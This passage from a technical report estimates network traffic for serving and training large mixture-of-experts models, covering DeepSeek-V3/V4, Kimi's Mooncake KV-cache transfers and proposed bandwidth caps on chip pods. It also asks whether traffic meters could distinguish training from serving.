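Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, also from 2026, contains such a calculation, covering the maximum number of tokens a rack could process and how many bytes those tokens take up. The company's pod is one Nvidia rack with 72 chips and 13.5 TB of fast memory. It serves a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion weights, the size Lucid assumes for Anthropic's Claude Fable. At one byte per weight, the model leaves more than half of the memory free for KV caches and activations.

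Lucid has not yet built or tested the design, and the sizing comes from an appendix that Claude, Anthropic's AI, generated. Readers can easily redo the arithmetic, but checking the inputs is harder.

For prompts, Lucid assumes in the appendix that the rack runs at half its peak speed, or 360 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and that each token uses 400 billion weights at two operations each. The rack can then read 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes of plain text per token, this is 1.8 MB/s. Lucid triples the figure to allow for encryption, message headers and repeated transmissions, which gives 5–6 MB/s.

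Images need more data per input token, about 50–150 bytes according to the appendix, which cites no source for the range. A rack that mostly reads images would take in 30–60 MB/s.

Answers are smaller. Each decode step reads about 6 TB of weights from memory, so the rack completes only about 90 steps per second. With about a thousand requests in progress at once, it generates about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1–2 MB/s of text. Output rises to 10 MB/s if users ask for embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

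The design sends each request to a randomly chosen rack. That rack may not have the earlier part of the conversation in its KV cache, so every request has to include the whole conversation. This doesn't change the estimate, which already assumes that the rack processes prompts at its maximum speed. Web searches and other tools run outside the rack, and their results come back as new requests.

Lucid sets the cap at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. That is about twice the highest estimate for image-heavy work and more than twenty times the estimate for text. Loading the 6 TB model through the capped link would take about 13 hours.

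The cap may still be too low for some ordinary services, because Lucid sized it for the largest model the rack is supposed to serve, and smaller models get through more tokens. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so by Lucid's arithmetic the same rack could read nearly eleven times as many. Text would then need about 60 MB/s, which fits. A model of that size reading mostly images would need over 300 MB/s, which doesn't. (These are upper bounds, since the arithmetic leaves out the cost of attention.)

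Lucid's estimate doesn't cover image-generating models. At the rate in the two-node experiment, 72 A100s would send out 25–50 MB/s, depending on whether one or two chips generated each image. That rate also fits under the cap, but newer chips are faster and would use more of it.

### Caps and estimates per chip

The way an operator packages text affects the volume of traffic more than the text itself does. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* uses the throughput that DeepSeek published for its own service to estimate that 256 Nvidia chips together generate 385,000 tokens per second. When a service streams an answer, it sends each token in a separate message with an identifier, a time stamp and the name of the model. In Cankaya's example, the word "Hello" takes 228 characters. At 250 bytes per token, the 256 chips send out 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gb/s.

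By the same rule, Lucid's rack would send out 25 MB/s of text instead of 1–2 MB/s, still well below the cap. But 72 chips each producing 10,000 tokens per second, the rate Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, would send out 180 MB/s and exceed the cap. An operator could avoid this by sending bare tokens over the capped link and adding the packaging outside.

| Source | Group of chips | Cap | Cap per chip | Serving traffic of the group |
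|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 1 Mb/s | 0.008 Mb/s | 85 KB/s, estimated |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, experiment | 2 | 8 Mb/s (1 MB/s) | 4 Mb/s | 10 KB/s for text, up to 700 KB/s for images, measured |
| The same limit on a 72-chip node | 72 | 8 Mb/s | 0.11 Mb/s | 1.4 MB/s, estimated |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 1,000 Mb/s | 14 Mb/s | 5–6 MB/s for text, 30–60 MB/s with many images, estimated |
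| Cankaya | 256 | none proposed | none proposed | 96 MB/s for streamed text, estimated |

Lucid's cap per chip is about 1,800 times as high as Scher and Thiergart's, for three reasons. Lucid's newer chips and sparser model read 20 times as many tokens per second. Lucid also counts 12 bytes per token of text where Scher and Thiergart counted 17 bits, a factor of nearly 6. The remaining factor of 16 is extra headroom above the text estimate, which Lucid needs mainly for images.

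Without compression, the lower cap looks too low for current text services. DeepSeek's throughput, scaled to a pod of 128 chips, is about 192,000 generated tokens per second. Sending each token as a 17-bit number, with no other data, would take 3.3 Mb/s, over three times what Scher and Thiergart would allow.

All these estimates count only the data users send and receive. In the DeepSeek system behind Cankaya's figures, each group of chips that generates answers spans 18 servers, or 144 chips. Neither a pod of 128 chips nor a rack of 72 could hold such a group, so some of its expert traffic would also have to cross the capped link.

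## DeepSeek-V3, trained and served with the same kind of exchange

DeepSeek has published enough about that system to estimate its expert traffic, and it has described the training of the same model in about as much detail. This makes it possible to compare training and serving a large mixture-of-experts model on the same kind of chip, which the two-node experiment couldn't do. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, so the two have the same architecture and the same number of weights, 671 billion. The company's statistics cover both services together.

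The chips are Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with regulations. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes nodes with eight of these chips and eight InfiniBand cards, so each chip has its own link to the other nodes, at 50 GB/s in each direction. NVLink carries about 160 GB/s in practice, only three or four times as much as the InfiniBand link. Several of DeepSeek's choices follow from that small difference.

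### Layouts for training and for serving

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a pipeline of 16 stages, with each layer's experts spread over 64 chips in eight nodes. Each copy of the model therefore took 1,024 chips, and the cluster held two copies. DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink is too slow for it.

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate chips when serving the model. According to its *Day 6* overview, posted in its open-infra-index repository in 2025, a prefill unit has 32 chips on four nodes (EP32) and a decode unit has 144 chips on 18 nodes (EP144). In each layer, a prefill chip holds nine routed experts and a decode chip holds two. Both layouts hold 288 routed experts, 32 more than the model has, because DeepSeek duplicates the busiest ones so that the chips holding them don't delay the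 rest. Every chip also has a copy of the shared expert, a small feed-forward network that all tokens use.

The decode unit is large because the model is sparse. Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so an average expert receives one token in 32. At every decode step, a chip has to read an expert's weights from memory whether the expert processes one token or several hundred, so it is more efficient to process many tokens together. DeepSeek reports an average of about 14,800 generated tokens per second per decode node, or 1,850 per chip, and 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. These rates imply about 88 answers in progress on each chip and nearly 13,000 in the whole unit, which gives each expert about 400 tokens per step.

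The technical report, written earlier, describes a larger decode unit of 320 chips on 40 nodes. Each chip held a single expert. The routed experts took up 256 chips, and the other 64 held duplicates of routed experts and copies of the shared expert. DeepSeek treated the shared expert as a routed expert that received every token, so each token's vector had to travel to nine experts. In the later layout, every chip has a copy of the shared expert, so the vector travels to only eight. DeepSeek doesn't explain why it shrank the unit, but perhaps it was because a smaller one needs fewer simultaneous users to keep it busy.

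### One expert layer

V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three have experts. When a token's vector $\mathbf{u}$ reaches an expert layer, the router first compares it with a learned vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ for each expert, which gives the score $s_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{u}^{T}\mathbf{e}_i)$. (When choosing experts, the router also adds a small correction that steers tokens away from overloaded ones.)

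DeepSeek divides the experts into eight groups of 32, and in training each group sits on one node. For each token, the router adds up the two best scores in each group, keeps the four groups with the highest sums, and picks the eight highest-scoring experts from those. This limits each token to four nodes.

Dispatch comes next, in the same number formats as in V4: one byte per value on the way to the experts and two on the way back, where accuracy matters more. Each expert puts the vector through three matrix multiplications. In the combine step, the token's own chip puts everything together:

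$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{u}+\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{shared}}(\mathbf{u})+\sum_{i\in E} g_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(\mathbf{u})$$

$E$ is the set of eight chosen experts, and the weights $g_i$ are their scores, rescaled to add up to one.

Training and decode send vectors through the network differently. In training, a chip sends one copy of the vector over InfiniBand to each chosen node, where NVLink, which is faster, passes it on to the chips that hold the experts. A vector bound for two experts on the same node therefore crosses InfiniBand only once. Each node adds up its experts' results before sending them back by the same route. In decode, each copy goes directly to the expert's chip over InfiniBand so that it arrives sooner.

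### Traffic per chip in serving

For each generated token, the decode unit moves eight copies of a 7,168-value vector, at three bytes per value for the round trip, in 58 layers:

- data per token: 8 × 7,168 × 3 × 58 = 9.98 MB
- traffic per chip: 9.98 MB × 1,850 tokens per second = 18.5 GB/s

If the load is even, each chip sends 18.5 GB/s and receives the same amount, since it holds some tokens and runs experts for tokens held on other chips. That is 37% of its network card's capacity. About one in 18 of these transfers stays within a node, so about 17.4 GB/s per chip goes to other nodes. The answers, at 17 bits per token, come to about 4 KB/s per chip, so the chips exchange nearly five million bytes for every byte of answer.

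We can check the throughput against DeepSeek's totals for the day. In 24 hours the two services took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. At 73,700 input tokens per second per prefill node and 14,800 generated tokens per second per decode node, this would occupy 95.5 prefill nodes and 131.4 decode nodes, or 226.9 in total. DeepSeek reports an average of 226.75. The rates therefore appear to be averages over all the time the nodes spent serving, including quiet periods, and a unit would exceed 18.5 GB/s when busy.

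Other operators report somewhat higher results for the same model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the developers of the serving software SGLang generated 22,300 tokens per second per node on H100s, or 28 GB/s per chip by the same arithmetic. vLLM, another open-source serving project, reports 2,200 tokens per second per chip on H200s, which would be 22 GB/s.

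The estimate leaves out a few small items. The one-byte format needs a scaling factor for every 128 values, which adds a few percent to the dispatch. V3 can also guess a second token ahead and check the guess in the next step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of the guesses are right, but V3 sends the wrong ones to the experts too. If the service used this method, its traffic would be up to about a tenth higher, plus the guessing layer's own traffic.

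During prefill, 56.3% of the input tokens came from stored KV caches and needed no new computation, which leaves about 32,200 tokens per second per node, or 4,030 per chip. According to the technical report, prefill sends vectors the same way as training, with one copy per node. A prefill unit has only four nodes, one of which is the token's own, so at most three copies cross the network. This comes to 3.7 MB per token and 15.1 GB/s per chip. However, Zhao and colleagues write that online serving leaves the whole exchange to the network cards, which may mean that prefill no longer merges copies bound for the same node. In that case, about 30 GB/s per chip would leave the node.

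Suppose a 144-chip decode unit is split, with 128 chips in one of Scher and Thiergart's pods and the other 16 elsewhere. If every chip exchanges equal amounts of data with every other, the pod has to send out about 260 GB/s. That is twice what they calculated for a pod training Llama and about two million times their cap.

### Traffic per chip in training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 1,543 tokens per second per chip. Two other published figures agree with this. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens per day, and it took 19.926 seconds for a step of 15,360 sequences with 4,096 tokens each. Both work out at 1,542. (A chip in training holds only some of the layers, but it handles correspondingly more tokens, so this average still gives the right traffic per chip.)

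In training, each token makes at most four crossings per exchange instead of eight, but the backward pass adds two exchanges. One sends the gradient of each expert's output to the expert, and the other returns the gradient of the expert's input. DeepSeek again uses one byte per value toward the expert and two on the return, so the total rises from three bytes per value to six. DeepSeek also recomputes some intermediate results to save memory, but none that would require repeating an exchange.

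| | Decode | Prefill | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that cross the network, per layer | 8 | up to 3 | up to 4 |
| Bytes per value | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Data per token, 58 layers | 10.0 MB | 3.7 MB | 10.0 MB |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,850 | 4,030 | 1,542 |
| Traffic per chip, each way | 18.5 GB/s | 15.1 GB/s | 15.4 GB/s |

Training and decode move exactly the same amount per token because, in training, the node limit halves the traffic and the backward pass doubles it. The exact match is a coincidence that would disappear with a different limit or another way of forwarding copies, but the general similarity doesn't depend on it. If a token's own node is one of its four destination nodes half of the time, as random placement would imply, training traffic drops to 13.5 GB/s.

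The training estimate of 15.4 GB/s may be low. The technical report gives a computation-to-communication ratio of about 1:1, but at the 40 GB/s that Zhao and colleagues treat as realistic for a network card, 15.4 GB/s would keep the link busy for less than 40% of each step. The ratio may include forwarding over NVLink, which the estimate leaves out.

DeepSeek has given no figure for gradient traffic, but the layout allows an upper bound, which we can use to check whether the expert exchange also outweighs the gradients. DeepSeek divides the routed experts' 654 billion weights among the 1,024 chips of a model copy. It divides the remaining 17 billion only by pipeline stage, so all 64 chips of a stage hold the same ones and have to synchronize them. One complication is that the pipeline schedule, DualPipe, feeds the batch in from both ends, which requires each chip to keep the weights of two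 stages.

- routed experts: 2 × 654 billion ÷ 1,024 = 1.28 billion weights per chip
- everything else: 2 × 17 billion ÷ 16 = 2.13 billion weights per chip
- gradients, at four bytes each: 13.6 GB per chip
- traffic, if a chip sends this amount twice per step: 27.2 GB ÷ 19.9 seconds = 1.4 GB/s

A ring all-reduce sends slightly less than twice the data, and chips in the same node can add up their gradients over NVLink first, so the true figure for gradient traffic is probably lower. Transfers between pipeline stages add about 0.7 GB/s, assuming two bytes per value. Expert exchange is therefore around ten times as large as gradient synchronization, even on assumptions that probably overstate the gradient traffic.

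The result also holds for the smaller batches used early in training. DeepSeek began with 3,072 sequences per step, a fifth of the final number, and raised the number over the first 469 billion of 14.8 trillion tokens. Steps with a fifth as many sequences take a fifth as long, so gradient traffic per second is five times as high. That is up to 7 GB/s, still less than half the traffic from the expert exchange.

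A meter at the edge of a model copy would record none of the expert exchange, which stays within groups of 64 chips. At every step, each 1,024-chip copy sends the other its 671 billion gradients, or 2.7 TB, which averages 135 GB/s. That is 0.13 GB/s per chip, less than a hundredth of what each chip sends to experts on other chips. The 135 GB/s total is close to the 131 GB/s for one pod in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, which had an eighth as many chips.

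### The bound of 14.76 milliseconds

Zhao and colleagues also use the size of the expert exchange to work out how fast V3 could possibly generate text for one user. They imagine one expert per chip, as in the 320-chip layout, and batches of 32 tokens per chip. At 50 GB/s, the dispatch and combine for one layer take

$$\frac{(1+2)\times 32\times 9\times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{50\ \text{GB/s}}=120.96\ \mu\text{s}$$

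The nine counts the eight routed experts and the shared one. To keep the chips busy, DeepSeek alternates two such batches, so that one computes while the other communicates. In the best case, all the computation finishes within the time spent communicating. A layer then takes as long as two exchanges, 241.92 microseconds, and 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds. No user could get more than about 67 tokens per second, unless the model produces several tokens in one step.

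The original calculation uses round numbers. With 7,168 values, 58 expert layers and the eight copies of the newer layout, the bound falls to 12.8 milliseconds. With a realistic bandwidth of 40 GB/s, the original calculation gives 18.5 milliseconds. The actual service ran at 20 to 22 tokens per second, or about 48 milliseconds per token. Zhao and colleagues say that real conversations are often much longer than their calculation assumes, and attention then takes up most of the time.

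At the bound, the network card is in constant use, so an operator who wants answers to appear faster has a reason to run the decode network near capacity or buy a faster one. Zhao and colleagues repeat the calculation for a 72-chip rack with 900 GB/s of NVLink and get 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second, a speed that nobody had tested. The SGLang developers did run the model on such racks. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 generated tokens per second per chip. If the vectors have the same format as on DeepSeek's chips, this rate produces about 76 GB/s of expert traffic per chip, more than an H800's network card could carry.

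### Differences inside the exchange

The average traffic rate is thus weak evidence of whether DeepSeek's chips are training or serving. Other features of the exchange are stronger evidence, though a simple byte counter can't measure some of them.

Message size is the most obvious difference between serving and training. With 88 answers in progress per chip, divided into two batches, a decode chip dispatches about 44 tokens at a time. It sends about 350 copies of these to 143 other chips, so each destination gets two or three vectors, or about 17 KB. For training, Zhao and colleagues tested the exchange with 4,096 tokens per chip, the length of one training sequence. If each token goes to four of the eight nodes, a chip sends about 2,050 vectors, or 15 MB, to its counterpart on each node, which is more than 800 times as much per destination as in decode. Prefill traffic should look more like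 training traffic.

DeepSeek's communication library has high-throughput routines for training and prefill and low-latency ones for decode, according to the company's *open infra index* (2025). Even small delays matter when an exchange takes about 120 microseconds. Zhao and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for a 64-byte message between chips on the same InfiniBand switch and 3.7 microseconds across switches. In decode, the chips control the network cards directly to avoid a further delay from the node's main processor.

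These choices have measurable effects inside the node. In training, each vector that arrives over InfiniBand usually goes on over NVLink to about two experts. In decode, the network cards handle the expert exchange, which should use NVLink very little. Training also uses up to 20 of the chip's 132 processing blocks for communication. A verifier with access to the chips' own counters could see both differences, but prefill resembles training in both respects, so they can't distinguish training from serving in general.

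Only training involves backward exchanges. Li, Liu and colleagues found in a smaller model that the same pattern of senders and receivers recurs when the gradients go back through the experts. To detect this repetition, a verifier would have to record how much each chip sends to every other chip and match the records over time. DualPipe complicates the matching by running the forward pass of one part of the batch at the same time as the backward pass of another. The ratio of bytes going out to bytes coming back would not reveal the backward exchanges, because DeepSeek uses one byte per value going out and two coming back in both passes.

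The remaining training traffic comes from gradient synchronization and the pipeline. DeepSeek's serving layout uses neither, although other operators do serve models with pipeline parallelism. On a single chip, both are easy to miss next to 15 GB/s of expert traffic. A verifier who knew which chips formed an expert group could subtract the traffic inside the group and examine the rest.

DeepSeek designed much of its layout around the H800. A developer with faster NVLink might use tensor parallelism in training, which would produce more traffic inside each node. DeepSeek limits each token to four nodes because NVLink is about four times as fast as the network cards. The figures above therefore apply to one well-documented system, and a company with other hardware could have a different ratio between training and serving.

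### What changed in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* drops the limit on how many nodes a token may visit. If every copy of a token crosses the network separately and the backward pass uses the same formats as V3's, the larger V4 model generates 7.9 MB of expert traffic per token in serving and 15.7 MB, about twice as much, in training.

DeepSeek also changed when the data move. Normally, a layer's experts wait until the dispatch is complete, then compute, and then send everything back. The V4 software divides the experts into small groups called waves. Each wave starts computing as soon as its tokens have arrived, while the network brings in the tokens for the next wave and takes away the results of the previous one. A single program on the chip handles all of this. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, it ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary serving as good software without this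 overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delay matters most, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning.

Overlapping communication with computation spreads the same number of bytes per token more evenly over each layer's running time. Each layer also finishes sooner, so the chips send more bytes per second.

For how fast a network has to be, DeepSeek gives a simple rule. Let $h$ be the length of a token's vector and $d$ the width of an expert's inner layer, which is 3,072 in the larger V4 model. Sending one token to one expert and back takes $3h$ bytes, and the expert's computation takes $6hd$ operations. The network can keep up if the chip's computing speed $C$ and bandwidth $B$ satisfy

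$$\frac{C}{B}\le\frac{6hd}{3h}=2d=6{,}144\ \text{operations per byte}$$

One GB/s of bandwidth is then enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. For V3, whose experts have an inner width of 2,048, the same formula gives 4,096 operations per byte, so V4 needs a third less bandwidth for the same amount of expert computation. DeepSeek's matrix software reaches 1,350 trillion operations per second on chips of the H800's generation. At that speed, V4 would still need 220 GB/s per chip, more than the combined capacity of four of the H800's network cards.

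The rule implies, though DeepSeek doesn't discuss it, that very heavy expert traffic would, if anything, suggest to a verifier that chips are serving a model rather than training one. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass but, with V3's formats, sends the same number of bytes. Over a full training step, an expert therefore performs $18hd$ operations for $6h$ bytes, or $3d$ per byte, compared with $2d$ in serving. If two chips do expert computations at the same speed and every copy crosses the network, the one doing prefill sends one and a half times as much data as the one in training in the same time.

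Compression could lower the figures for both. Zhao and colleagues tried a more compact number format for the results that experts send back, but converting to and from it could make the exchange take 50% to 100% longer, so they gave it up. Others are still working on compressing these activations, as in *Communicate the Change* (2026).

V4 also halves the traffic from the experts' gradients by sending each one in two bytes instead of V3's four. To avoid accumulating rounding errors, DeepSeek no longer adds the gradients up as they pass from chip to chip. Instead, each chip sends its gradients directly to the chips responsible for them, which sum them at higher precision. This matters for anyone hoping to recognize training by the type of exchange, because the first part of gradient synchronization is now an all-to-all, the same type of operation as the exchange between experts.

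## Kimi's serving system and the transfer of KV caches between machines

In DeepSeek's system, expert traffic stays within each prefill or decode unit, but the KV cache of every prompt still has to move from a prefill unit to a decode unit. The proposed caps on pods allow only for text and images, not for this transfer.

The best-documented system that works this way is Mooncake, which serves Kimi, the chatbot from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Mooncake* that the system ran on thousands of nodes and processed more than 100 billion tokens a day.

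### Why Mooncake separates prefill from decode

At each decode step, a chip produces one token for every answer in progress. If it also reads a new prompt in that step, all those answers are delayed. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that on a single H100 running Llama 3.1 8B with 200 answers in progress, reading one new prompt of 1,024 tokens slowed decode by about 48%.

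One remedy keeps prompt processing and decoding on the same chips. The software cuts the prompt into chunks and adds one to each decode step, so that no step takes very long. All nodes then do the same work, which makes scheduling easier, and the decode steps use more of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

In *Mooncake*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) considered running prefill and decode on the same nodes but kept them separate for two reasons. First, long prompts are faster to read on several nodes at once, which calls for a different division of the model than decode does. Second, a cache takes up memory on the chip for as long as its prompt is being read, and reading in small chunks between decode steps takes longer. A separate prefill node can send each layer's cache away as soon as it is ready. Mooncake still reads a prompt on a decode node if the prompt is short enough to process in one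 piece without delaying other users too much.

Moonshot says Mooncake lets Kimi handle 115% more requests on one type of chip and 107% more on another than its previous systems. Those gains come from the whole design, including a shared store of old caches, so they don't show how much the separation contributes. But other operators have also adopted the separation, and Li and colleagues say all the major serving frameworks now support it.

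### How large a KV cache is

Attention in each layer consists of several parallel parts called heads. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, give the size of the cache for one token as

$$\text{bytes per token}=2\times L\times H\times d\times s$$

The 2 stands for keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads that store their own keys and values, $d$ the length of each key or value, and $s$ the bytes per number. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 such heads, and keys and values of 128 two-byte numbers each, which comes to 131,072 bytes per token. The cache for a 2,048-token prompt is therefore 268 million bytes (256 MiB). The prompt takes up about 4.4 KB at 17 bits per token.

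DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shared vector of 576 numbers per layer, so the calculation no longer includes the number of heads or the factor of 2 for separate keys and values. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, a token needs 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, the figure that Zhao and colleagues publish. DeepSeek-V3 therefore has a smaller cache per token than Llama 3.1 8B, even though it is a much larger model.

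| Model | Cache per token | 2,048 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 0.14 GB | 9.2 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131 KB | 0.27 GB | 17 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 328 KB | 0.67 GB | 43 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 1.06 GB | 68 GB |

With the longest prompt in the table, the cache of Llama 3.1 8B takes up more memory than the model's own weights.

### One request through Mooncake

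Qin and colleagues give an example of two requests that reached Kimi about three seconds apart, with prompts of 6,955 and 6,472 tokens. The first 6,144 tokens were the same in both. The sizes below are for the second request and assume the stand-in model that Moonshot used for its published experiments in 2024, which has the dimensions of Llama 2 70B. That model's KV cache takes 328 KB per token.

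A scheduler called Conductor divides the prompt into blocks of 512 tokens and computes a key for each block from its contents and everything before it. Conductor compares keys to find the machines that already hold the cache for the start of the prompt. It then estimates how long the user would wait for the first token with each prefill node, counting the queue, the computation and any transfer of cached blocks, and picks a node with a short wait. It also picks a decode node. If no decode node is likely to have room, Conductor rejects the request before any work starts.

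The prefill node loads the 2.0 GB cache of the 6,144 shared tokens. Any blocks held in another machine's memory cross the network. The node computes only the remaining 328 tokens, which add about 0.1 GB. Meanwhile, it sends the full 2.1 GB cache to the decode node's main memory. Once the full cache has arrived, the decode node loads it onto its chips and adds the request to its next batch.

The answer was 26 tokens long, or about 55 bytes. To produce it, the system may have moved 4.1 GB between machines.

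For a much longer prompt, Mooncake can join several prefill nodes into a pipeline, where different nodes work on different chunks of the prompt at the same time. This needs much less communication between nodes than tensor parallelism would. In the stand-in model, each node sends the next a 16 KB vector per token, a twentieth the size of the token's cache. A verifier who took pipeline traffic as a sign of training would mistake this serving traffic for training.

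### Three ways to move a cache

Mooncake usually streams the cache layer by layer during prefill, which avoids an extra wait if the link is fast enough. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a typical coding-agent turn with Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s. The cache is about 22 GB, or 5.5 GB per chip. Prefill takes only 176 milliseconds because most of the context was already cached. If each chip has its own 400 Gb/s link, which Yoon and Yu assume delivers 45 GB/s, the transfer takes 121 milliseconds and ends before prefill does. With half that bandwidth, the transfer takes 243 milliseconds and the user waits an extra 67 milliseconds.

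With vLLM's NIXL connector, the decode side pulls the cache after prefill finishes. The user then waits for the entire transfer, which takes 121 or 243 milliseconds in this example. The number of bytes is the same either way, but pulling the cache leaves the link idle during prefill and then fills it.

The remaining method is to fetch an old cache from a shared store. Mooncake Store combines spare main memory and disks from all the nodes into one petabyte-scale pool, and discards the least recently used blocks when it runs out of space. It copies popular blocks to several nodes because nearly every request needs some of them, such as those for the instructions an operator puts before each conversation. In Moonshot's tests, the shared pool had a usable cache up to 2.36 times as often as separate stores on each node, and cut prefill computing time by up to 48%.

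Fetching is worthwhile only if it is faster than computing the same cache again. Qin and colleagues express this as a minimum bandwidth $B$ for a node with computing speed $G$:

$$B>G\,\frac{2ds}{g\,(4pd+22d^2)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a token's vector in the model (not of a single key), $p$ is the number of cached tokens, $s$ is again the bytes per number, and $g$ is the number of query heads that share one set of keys and values. The right-hand side is the rate at which the node could produce the cache itself if it ran at full speed. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 8,192 cached tokens, that rate is 6 GB/s on a node with eight A800 chips and 19 GB/s on one with eight H800s. Both rates are well within the capacity of a network built for such nodes. Zhang reports in *Disaggregated Architecture for LLM Inference* that Mooncake's transfer software moved a 40 GB cache at 87 GB/s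 over four 200 Gb/s links and at 190 GB/s over eight 400 Gb/s links.

These large transfers consist of many small pieces. In Zhang's benchmark for DeepSeek-R1, a prompt of about 4,000 tokens has a 288 MB cache made up of 1,952 blocks, each with a 128 KB part and a 16 KB part. The smaller part is about the size of the data a DeepSeek decode chip sends to another chip in one expert exchange, so message size alone wouldn't reliably identify a cache transfer.

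### Cache size divided by prefill time

A verifier who measures traffic needs to know how fast caches leave a machine. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot and Tsinghua University, defines the KV throughput of a group of chips serving one model as

$$\Phi(l)=\frac{S(l)}{T(l)}$$

where $S(l)$ is the size of the cache for a prompt of $l$ tokens and $T(l)$ is the time that prefill takes. If the network carries less than this, prefill eventually has to wait for it. The table gives the paper's measurements on nodes with eight Nvidia H200 chips, converted to gigabytes per second.

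| Model | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.52 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (hybrid) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (hybrid) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Moonshot's internal model, 1 trillion weights (hybrid) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Ring-2.5-1T (hybrid) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

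In the first two models, every layer keeps keys and values for the whole prompt. Their KV throughput rises with prompt length at first, because short prompts leave much of the chips' computing capacity unused. It falls for very long prompts because attention computation grows with the square of the prompt length, while the cache grows linearly.

Hybrid models keep a full KV cache in only a minority of their layers. The other layers store a fixed-size summary or only the most recent tokens. For Moonshot's internal model, the published cache sizes fit a fixed 180 MB or so plus 17 KB per token.

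For DeepSeek's service, the rate follows from the 73,700 input tokens per second that the company reports for each prefill node:

- all input tokens: 73,700 × 70,272 bytes = 5.2 GB/s per node
- only the tokens that were not already cached: 32,200 × 70,272 bytes = 2.3 GB/s per node

The first figure is an upper bound on the average, since a decode node may still hold part of the cache from an earlier turn. Yoon and Yu write that DeepSeek, like Mooncake, sends the full cache every turn. If so, the average is close to the bound.

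Each of the eight chips accounts for 0.65 GB/s of the 5.2 GB/s, about 4% of the expert traffic estimated for prefill, so the transfer would barely change the reading of a meter on each chip. But a meter at the edge of a four-node prefill unit would record 21 GB/s going out, while the text of the prompts coming in would be only about 0.6 MB/s. If that unit were a pod, its outgoing traffic would be about 166,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap and 166 times Lucid Computing's. A 128-chip pod of four such units would send out 83 GB/s, not far below the 131 GB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for a pod in training.

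### Agents send the same context many times

A session with a chatbot or coding agent has many turns, and each turn adds a little to a long context. Yoon and Yu use a record of 4,300 coding-agent sessions by 43 developers. Among the turns that fit into Llama 3.1 70B's context window, the median context was 66,700 tokens long, of which only about 1,100 were new. The prefill side still has the KV cache for the earlier tokens, so it computes only the part for the new ones, about 0.4 GB. But if the decode chips chosen for the turn don't hold the earlier part, the whole 22 GB cache has to cross the network again.

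KV throughput is then far higher than in the table above, because the full cache moves in the time it takes to process 1,100 new tokens. For such turns, Yoon and Yu calculate a median of 28.6 GB/s per H100, using prefill times they measured. That is 44 times the 0.65 GB/s for DeepSeek and more than half of what a 400 Gb/s link can carry. Most of the gap comes from the small share of new tokens, and the rest from Llama's larger cache. The figure applies only during the prefill of such turns, so it isn't a chip's average traffic over a day.

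The transfers appear to be a burden in production. Yoon and Yu compared the hourly average transfer and prefill times for one application in a trace published by Alibaba. Over one week, the median ratio of transfer time to prefill time was 1.10, so moving the cache typically took slightly longer than computing it.

How often a cache has to move depends on the scheduler. In Yoon and Yu's model, only 7.6% of turns need a full transfer if the operator keeps each session on the same decode chips. Load balancing makes it harder to keep sessions in place. In the Alibaba data, the least busy decode group changed from one five-minute period to the next 42% of the time, so a scheduler that always chose the least busy group would often move sessions.

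Li and colleagues propose letting the decode chips read later prompts in a conversation themselves. In their test, reading new tokens on top of an existing cache slowed decode by about 2%, compared with 48% for a fresh prompt. Conversations in their data averaged 3.1 turns, so sending the cache only on the first turn would cut the number of transfers by two thirds. They estimate that network load would fall by about 75%, which is plausible because later caches are larger. They tested the system on a single node with four chips and simulated slower networks by adding delays.

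The amount of cache traffic is therefore a poor indicator of how many users a service has. With the same model and the same users, one operator could generate several times as much cache traffic as another because of its scheduling rules.

### One-way flows

Most serving software sends caches in only one direction. Li and colleagues describe prefill nodes as producers and decode nodes as consumers, with no channel back. Lin and colleagues note that the size and destination of a transfer are known once prefill finishes. In Mooncake both can be predicted earlier, because Conductor chooses the decode node at the start and the length of the prompt determines the size.

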